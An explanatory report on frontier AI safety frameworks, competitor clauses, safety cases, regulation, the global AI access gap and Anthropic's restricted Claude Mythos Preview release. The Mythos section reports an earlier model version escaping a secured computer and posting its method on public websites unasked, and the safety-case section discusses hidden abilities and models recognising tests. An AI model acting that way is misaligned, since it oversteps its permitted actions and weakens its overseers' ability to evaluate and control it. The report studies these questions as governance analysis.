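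The Critical level had its first real use in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach it for hacking. By then, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold evidently affected how OpenAI worked, though the break-in was also a reason for the pause.

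A more basic criticism of OpenAI's framework is that it doesn't say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but, for this reason, not much of a commitment. There is also some doubt about who carries out the framework's assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for them. OpenAI says the team still exists.

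Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which aim to identify the abilities that could cause severe harm if the company took no further precautions. Before the general release of a model that reaches one of these levels, an internal governance body has to accept the argument that the safeguards are adequate. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which start a proportionate assessment earlier. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, Google also strengthened its security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders. Anthropic had relaxed its own standard on insiders a year earlier, so two companies with broadly similar worries about weapons can still require quite different protections.

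### When a competitor goes first

If a rival has already released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, holding back a similar one may prevent little harm. All three companies have made some allowance for this.

| Date | Company | How rivals can affect its standard | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
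| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None spelled out |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all relevant rivals have strong protections | Board and trust must approve if the case rests largely on marginal risk |

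OpenAI's change attracted the most attention at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This contrast is a little misleading, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities could already have qualified for release if its safeguards were good enough. The new policy allowed a rival's behaviour to change how good those safeguards had to be.

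Anthropic's 2026 version goes further than its old exception. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those that cross its automated-research threshold. A model that could help with biological weapons but could not automate research would not trigger them. Even for a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If one serious rival is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell, neither promise requires a delay. In 2025, by contrast, uncertainty about Opus 4 had required more protection.

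Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It says the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. It also promises to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' when it relies on marginal risk and the industry's overall risk is high, which gives outsiders at least something to check.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

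That worry applies to any competitor clause. If each company may relax its safeguards because another has, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this only a little, since the company could keep it by being slightly more protective than a rival with very poor safeguards. Its other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, still allows small increases to add up.

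### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a model like Opus 4, the main claim might be that offering it to the public will not make a biological attack by a small group significantly more likely. The argument could be that an attacker would need both useful help from the model and a way past its safeguards. Trials with volunteers would test how much the model helps, and attempted jailbreaks would test the safeguards. The argument also has to show that this evidence supports the claim. Even a hundred failed jailbreaks are weak evidence if the testers were less skilled or less patient than a real attacker.

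Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this kind of structure. Its section on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Other claims concern whether the models have dangerous goals, and whether Anthropic's monitoring and restrictions would limit the harm if they did. Claim 7 is that the company has considered the right threats. If it has not, the other claims could all be correct and still not cover the real danger.

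In Claim 3, Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely", which is stronger than any of the four supporting claims. In two of them, such misalignment is "unlikely"; in the other two, it is "somewhat unlikely". Combining them this way is legitimate if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first piece of evidence leaves a 20 per cent chance of misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each of the other three halves the odds. The odds are then 1 to 32, or about 3 per cent. But if those three all depend on the same assumption, such as the model not realising that it is being tested, they may count as only one piece of evidence. The odds would then be 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

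Unlike a bare assurance, a safety case gives critics specific claims to challenge. But Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, separately from its releases, though it promises an individual analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Outside review of the full report is automatic only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of a report.

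### SaferAI's grades

In December 2025 six researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published grades for the twelve companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers made 780 judgements, one for each company on each criterion, and gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each.

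Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
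| Governance | 20% | 75% |

One of the main gaps was the lack of a stated level of acceptable risk, and every company scored below 25 per cent on this measure. SaferAI wanted companies to state how likely a harm of a given severity could be before they would refuse to go ahead. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A company that sets no limit can decide what safeguards it is willing to provide and then call the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders also have no fixed limit against which to check whether the company's standard has slipped.

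Most companies scored near zero on plans to look for risks they had not thought of. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

These grades are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers assessed whether commitments were present more than how good they were, and acknowledged that scoring involved judgement. They measured the companies against an ideal that SaferAI researchers had helped to design. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore reflects how closely its document matched that ideal, not the share of its risks that it manages. The score also predates the February 2026 rewrite. The comparison with best existing practice is more informative, because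 it relies on commitments that at least one company had already made.

### The companies' defence

Anthropic responds to demands for precision by saying that too little is yet known for it to specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be sufficient. Its experience partly supports this. It found that testing every three months made its staff favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. Ziosi and colleagues likewise find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, partly because the technology changes quickly.

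Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model leads to a biological attack. If the model without safeguards would add a 1 in 500 chance, the safeguards must prevent 95 per cent of that risk. If the true figure is 1 in 50, they must prevent 99.5 per cent, and if it is 1 in 5,000, they need to prevent only half. Experts could easily disagree by that much, in which case the same limit could support almost any decision.

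But uncertainty about the risk is a weak reason for leaving out the limit. How much risk to impose on other people is mainly a moral and political choice, and a company can state its choice before it can measure the risk well. Others could then challenge the company's risk estimate and see which assumptions the decision depended on. A stated limit might give a false impression of precision, but publishing a range of estimates would reduce that problem.

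The defence is weaker still for governance, where SaferAI found the widest gap between the typical company and the best existing practice. A company needs no new science to appoint a risk officer or say who can veto a release. Precise rules also make failures visible. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had completed one round of tests three days late, which it could tell because its policy set a deadline. Showing that a model was not "sufficiently far" from a threshold would be much harder.

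### What governments require in writing

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to publish frameworks of this kind, though nobody had the power to enforce them. The companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. SaferAI marked companies down for leaving acceptable risk undefined, and defining it is close to what the signatories had promised to do. Competitor clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which made no exception for a rival's release.

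California turned part of this into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they manage risks from models they use only internally. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, since a company that commits to less is less likely to violate its framework.

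The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their frameworks and, before putting a model on the market, a report on its risks and safeguards. Under the Code, they must define risk levels and criteria for accepting risk, and must not proceed with a model that fails those criteria. This comes closer to what SaferAI asked for, but each company still writes its own criteria.

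Such requirements can lead a company to address a risk again after dropping it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation as well as hacking, weapons and loss of control.

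Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market.

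## 2023 to 2026: how unequal access is between countries

After a company releases a model to the public, where people live still affects whether they can use it, how soon and on what terms. These differences between countries make up the access gap. Some people cannot legally use the service, cannot afford it or have no internet connection. Some countries have no computers that could run a large model. People who do have access may find that the model writes their language badly, or may not know what to ask it for.

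No single statistic covers all of this. The best international figures measure AI use, which depends on all these obstacles but also on whether people who could use AI want to.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content on request) in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which adjusts anonymised data from Microsoft's own products for differences in device access and mobile use. The resulting estimates cover 147 economies.

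Microsoft's January report (Microsoft, 2026) compared the two halves of 2025, and its May report (Microsoft, 2026) added the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures, published in September, appear in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). "Global North" broadly means the richer countries.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Difference | North ÷ South |
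|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap has grown in percentage points. But use grew by about a quarter in both richer and poorer countries over the whole period, so the ratio between them has barely changed. *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (Irish Examiner, 1 July 2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI had also warned about uneven adoption and proposed a shared framework for responsible development.

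AI use varies widely between countries within such large groups. In the second quarter of 2026, more than 70 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, and 64.3 per cent in Singapore. The United States, where most of the leading models come from, ranked 21st with 33.0 per cent. According to the news site IT-Online, South Africa reached 23.1 per cent in the first quarter. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that Thailand, which has a higher average income than South Africa, was at 12.4 per cent in the same quarter and 13.4 per cent in the next. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between use and GDP, but income clearly doesn't explain all of the variation.

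Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, so those estimates are less certain. The 2025 figures cover half-years and the 2026 figures cover quarters, so the 2025 figures are more likely to include occasional users. The measure also counts someone who tried a free chatbot once the same as an engineer who works with a frontier model all day. It therefore gives little information about who uses the most capable models.

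### What one company's figures can show

Anthropic's Economic Index covers only its own product, Claude, but it measures how much people use it. In January, Anthropic (2026) gave this definition of its usage index:

*usage index = a country's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the working-age population*

Anthropic scores each country by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. In the scores published in September 2025, Singapore had 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On those figures, use per working-age person was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. India still ranked second in the world for total use that November because of its large population.

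Countries with 1 per cent higher GDP per head used Claude about 0.7 per cent more per head, on average. If that relationship holds over large differences, a country with ten times the GDP per head would use Claude about five times as much per head (10 to the power 0.7). Anthropic suggests that richer countries use Claude more because they have better internet connections and more office and technical work. It also says AI could widen differences in living standards, as electrification did.

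The gap between countries in Claude use was stable from August to November 2025, then grew slightly. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 countries with the heaviest use per head accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use in February, up from 45 per cent. The newest edition, from June, uses a different sampling method and focuses on how people work with Claude. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Australia had moved into first place, with more than six times the use expected for its population.

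These figures are good evidence about where people use Claude and how that is changing, but much weaker evidence about access to AI in general. A low score could mean that people can't afford Claude, prefer ChatGPT or DeepSeek, or live in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. China, for example, is nearly absent from the data because of Anthropic's own rules, so the data don't show how much people there use AI. A few programmers who use Claude all day can also raise a small country's score while most of its people never use it. Microsoft's estimates count people and cover many products, so they are a better guide to how widely AI has spread.

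### Electricity, internet and price

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated in November 2025 that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income ones. The figures come from national surveys and, where those are missing, the agency's own estimates. The World Bank and four other international agencies reported that about 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Most people in the poorest countries could not use any online model, so a decision to release one more widely does not directly affect them.

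Using AI requires an internet connection, but most people worldwide who have one don't use AI. About three quarters of the world's population used the internet in 2025, while Microsoft estimates that less than a fifth of working-age people use AI.

Price is the next obstacle. The standard paid versions of ChatGPT and Claude have cost $20 a month in the United States. The table compares that price with the World Bank's figures for gross national income per head in 2024, converted at market exchange rates, which suit a price charged in dollars.

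| Country | Income per head, per year | Per month | $20 as a share of monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country at the upper limit of the low-income group | $1,135 | $95 | 21% |
| India (lower-middle income) | about $2,650 | $221 | 9% |
| United States (high income) | about $83,700 | $6,975 | 0.3% |

An American would have to pay about $1,475 a month to spend the same share of average income as in the first row. Average income in most low-income countries is below the upper limit used in that row, so the share there would be more than 21 per cent. National income per head also includes company profits and averages rich and poor, so a typical worker usually has less income than the table shows.

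Companies can reduce this obstacle quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, at 399 rupees a month (about $4.50, or 2 per cent of average income), and that November it began giving new subscribers there a free year. Most large providers also have a free version, usually with tighter limits or weaker models. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic's paying customers could use all of its model classes, including Opus, then its most capable. Programmers who build products on a model usually pay for each unit of text, at the same dollar price in Nigeria as in Britain.

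### Where the computing power is

A person can use a hosted model without a data centre nearby. Local computing power matters more to a country that wants to train its own models, run a large open-weight model or keep sensitive records within its borders. It also gives a country a fallback if a foreign provider cuts it off.

In 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford found that only 32 countries, about one in six, had data centres specialised for AI. They looked at where large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, offered the necessary chips. Africa and South America had very few such sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured the capacity of individual AI supercomputers and found that, as of March 2025, about 75 per cent of the total was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent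 of the world's capacity, but only a very large error would change the general picture.

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) found that corporate spending on research and development was similarly concentrated, with 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounting for 40 per cent of the world total. It also found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, took no part in the major international initiatives on governing AI. These countries therefore have little say over rules that could determine which models reach them.

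Few of them could change this by building frontier models themselves. EconoTimes' *UN Official Warns Unequal AI Access Could Deepen Global Inequality* summarises World Bank guidance that most developing countries can't reasonably attempt to build such models in the near term, because it takes large data centres, chips, vast training data and world-class researchers. The Bank recommends using existing tools and adapting them to local needs.

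### Language and skills

Models learn mostly from text, and some languages have much less of it than others. MMLU-ProX, published in 2025, tested 36 models on the same questions in 29 languages. Models did well in widely written languages but worse in those with less available text, with gaps of up to 24.3 per cent. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps. Such tests rely on translated exam questions, so they may miss problems with local names, laws or ways of speaking.

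People may already be using AI more because models have become better at their languages. Microsoft credits improvements in Asian languages with part of the growth in Asia in early 2026, when South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the biggest gains. Use in South Korea rose from 37.1 to 40.6 per cent in a single quarter. The explanation is plausible, although other things changed in those countries at the same time and Microsoft, which sells AI products, has a commercial interest in it. If it is right, a new model can improve access more in one country than in another, even when it is released in both on the same day.

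Skills are harder to measure. The most useful evidence comes from Anthropic's March report, which compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group was about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, and the difference was still about 4 points after adjusting for the task, the model, the country and other factors. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The experienced group also probably looks better because people who got nothing out of Claude had stopped using it. Even so, the result suggests that people learn to use AI partly by using it.

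Better-educated populations may also get more sophisticated help from the same model. Anthropic's January report estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand users' requests and Claude's answers, and the two matched almost perfectly across countries. Coursework made up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries, with Indonesia at the top, so some of that use may be building skills for later.

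Some evidence suggests that poorer countries could gain a lot from AI. In a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users that Anthropic (2026) published in June, people outside high-income countries thought AI could do a larger share of their work than people in high-income countries did, by about 10 percentage points. But users in poorer countries were also more worried about job losses. The respondents were mostly technical workers and managers, so the survey can't show what AI would do for a farmer or a nurse who has never tried it.

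### Countries excluded by decision

Some people have the money, connection and skills to use a model, but a company or government has decided that they may not.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. Neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A country may be missing because of sanctions, local law, security concerns or a company's judgement that the market isn't worth the effort, and the lists don't usually include the reason. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking programmers in China and other unsupported places who had been using its models anyway. China also restricts foreign AI services, and its own companies build strong models, so people there lose access to particular products more than to advanced AI in general. People in a small country without its own AI industry would have fewer alternatives, though they could still download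 open-weight models.

Rich countries have also had to wait. Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the European Union until July, after an Irish regulator raised privacy questions. Italy's data-protection authority had already forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks that spring. These delays were short and came from laws that Europeans had chosen, whereas people in a country that a foreign company leaves off its list have no comparable say in the decision.

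In September 2025 Anthropic, which already restricted access by location, began refusing any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in a country it does not serve. For example, a start-up in Singapore can't use Claude if a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of it through a wholly owned holding company in the Cayman Islands, even if all the start-up's staff and customers are in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that such companies could use Claude's answers to train rival models. Without the rule, a company could get around the country restrictions by opening a foreign office. But the rule also excludes some businesses that pose no particular danger, because ownership is only a rough indicator of who might misuse a model.

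The US government came close to a much broader system. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. The rule set export controls on advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models, and it sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits | Few limits for companies based there |
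| Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore | A national cap, with more for companies that met security conditions | A licence needed, with exceptions for trusted companies' own data centres |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, plus Macau | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

The standard cap for a country in the middle group was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips in total through 2027. That would have been enough for roughly 780 clusters of the size Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3, but too few for the largest training projects. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards the cap. The rule would therefore have restricted where companies could build giant data centres much more than whether a hospital or university could run a model.

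The controls on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one. They also did not restrict ordinary use of hosted models, so someone in India could have gone on using ChatGPT, but OpenAI might have needed a licence to store the weights of a future model in an Indian data centre. This licence requirement matters if a government wants its citizens' data to stay in the country, or fears that a foreign provider will switch off the service.

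Some rich countries, including Switzerland, Singapore and Israel, were in the second group. Ten European Union member states were in the first group and the other seventeen were in the second. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The Commerce Department objected that the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The administration kept separate restrictions on chips for China. The rule's main limits never applied, so there is no evidence of how they would have affected the access gap.

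### Whether the newest model is what poorer countries lack

Many development researchers think poorer countries would gain more from better skills and institutions than from earlier access to frontier models. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that these countries' governments already have too much debt for expensive AI industrial policies, and often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. It describes better governance and conditions that let businesses use AI productively as a more affordable opportunity. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) also examines what promotes or inhibits adoption in the Global South besides technical capability. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), the UN Development Programme warned that AI could reverse a long decline in inequality between countries, and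 expected the countries that invest in skills, computing power and sound governance to benefit most.

The figures on use give this view some support. The United States has early access to almost everything, yet it trails twenty other countries in the share of people who use AI. Use also varies between US states, even though people in every state can buy the same models at the same prices. In February 2026 the five states with the heaviest use per head still accounted for 24 per cent of population-adjusted Claude use, compared with the roughly 10 per cent they would have had if use per head were equal across states. Anthropic found that the proportion of workers in computing and mathematical jobs explained nearly two thirds of the variation between states.

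But in the same data, those five states had accounted for 30 per cent six months earlier, so American states were converging while countries were not. One likely reason is that American states share the things that differ most between countries, such as affordable prices, good internet and a language that models handle well. They also share many institutions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of access from that of governance.

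Skills also depend partly on access. If people get better at using AI through practice, a government that waits until its workforce is ready for AI may be delaying the practice workers need.

The arguments about industrial policy don't settle the question of release. Even if a government is right not to spend borrowed money on chips, its citizens could benefit a great deal from using a foreign model through a service. The development researchers seem right about most everyday work, for which a good model from last year is probably enough. A teacher in Malawi is more likely to need electricity, a cheap plan and a model that writes decent Chichewa than the newest model.

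In cyber defence, what a defender needs depends on what attackers have. A bank in Nairobi may have skilled staff and fast internet, but if criminals can use a model that finds flaws the bank's tools miss, better training will only partly make up for it. In that case, access to the newest model matters a great deal, even in a country where few people use AI.

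## April and May 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview and picks who may use it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and said it would not offer the model to the public. About 50 organisations could use it, for cybersecurity only. A bank outside that group could not buy access. Claude Mythos 5, a separate model, succeeded it in June.

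### What the model could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. One of the hacking tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, used 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public collection. The model solved every puzzle in all ten attempts. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative, since a perfect score doesn't show how much harder the puzzles could get before the model failed.

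CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a general description of each one. Mythos Preview completed 83 per cent of 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's most capable model.

An attacker also has to turn a flaw into an exploit, a working way to use it. Anthropic tested whether its models could do this in an old version of the Firefox browser, using flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had earlier produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts. This time Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes to start from and five attempts at each, or 250 attempts per model. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, though nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws. Across this round and a second one that excluded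 those two, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's machine.

Outside testers tested an early version of the model on simulated networks. It was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. But the simulated networks had weak security and nobody defending them. The model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The testers expected it to do better with a larger computing budget.

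The most persuasive evidence came from software in everyday use. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The developers of all three had fixed the flaws before Anthropic described them.

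### Policy and judgement

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws would help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the harmful uses. It expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to have similar models soon, and wanted the people who maintain important software to start repairing it before then.

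According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking, did not require the decision. It did govern some other steps.

| What Anthropic did | Basis |
|---|---|
| Published an account of how the model changed its risk assessment | Required by the policy for a "significantly more capable" model |
| Applied filters against help with biological weapons | The policy's threshold for known weapons |
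| Spent 24 hours checking for dangerous behaviour before wide internal use | Judgement, and a first for the company |
| Kept the model from the public | Judgement about its hacking ability |
| Chose organisations that maintain critical software | Judgement about who could do the most good with it |

Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in the areas the policy does cover. It expected the risk from new kinds of biological weapon to stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty. Mythos Preview's hacking ability would therefore not have barred Anthropic from selling it widely under the policy. The policy also had no test for when the model would be safe enough to release.

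OpenAI's policy does cover hacking, yet OpenAI was less restrictive than Anthropic. It had rated GPT-5.4 "High" for hacking, added safeguards and released it to the public. A written threshold can therefore make a company add safeguards without making it withhold the model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without a written threshold for hacking, but a decision based on judgement is easier to reverse because doing so breaks no published rule.

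The system card also describes alarming behaviour by earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told it to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thinks it probably poses a greater risk from misalignment than any earlier model, because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. The company did not cite this risk as a reason for restricting access.

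Many people compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI was acting on general caution about a model it did not yet understand, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific danger. The contrast is fair, because OpenAI's monitoring found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was misused, while the developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had already had to fix flaws that Mythos Preview found.

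### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security and networking companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, and three others. Those three were Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in its announcement.

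Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. At those prices, a scan that reads ten million tokens of code and writes one million would cost $375, and $100 million would pay for about 267,000 such scans. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that later model at $8 and $40, less than a third of the Preview's prices.

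The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, such as looking for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, or staging attacks to test their defences. Partners were to tell one another what they learned, as far as they could. Anthropic promised to publish results within 90 days.

Anthropic monitored for misuse with classifiers that sorted activity into three categories. The first was work that almost never has a good purpose, such as writing a computer worm. The second was work with some legitimate uses but a high potential for harm, such as developing exploits. The third was common security work, such as looking for flaws. For Glasswing partners, the classifiers only raised alerts, but Anthropic planned to block the first category and much of the second in any similar model it released to the public.

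Anthropic published little about how it chose partners. It described them as carefully vetted but did not explain the vetting. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June and said each had to meet security requirements, but did not list them. It did give one common criterion, that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

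That criterion explains why the chosen organisations deserved access, but not why a similar organisation did not get it. It also favours makers of widely used software over the people who run it. That is a sensible use of scarce places, because one repair to Linux can protect millions of servers, but it does less for a hospital whose weak point is an old custom-built program. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. With about 200 members after the June expansion, Glasswing reached at most one in a thousand of them.

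### Ten thousand flaws and few known repairs

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 while testing the model on a new version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total, partly because describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

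Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model found 23,019 possible flaws. The table tracks those that the model or a human reviewer rated as serious.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
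| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

The model was right that a flaw existed about nine times out of ten, but only 62 per cent of the flaws it rated serious were both real and serious. If the partners' figure relied on the model's ratings to the same extent, the true number of serious flaws would be closer to 6,000 than 10,000. Some of the 530 reports were also unchecked, because certain maintainers asked to receive findings directly.

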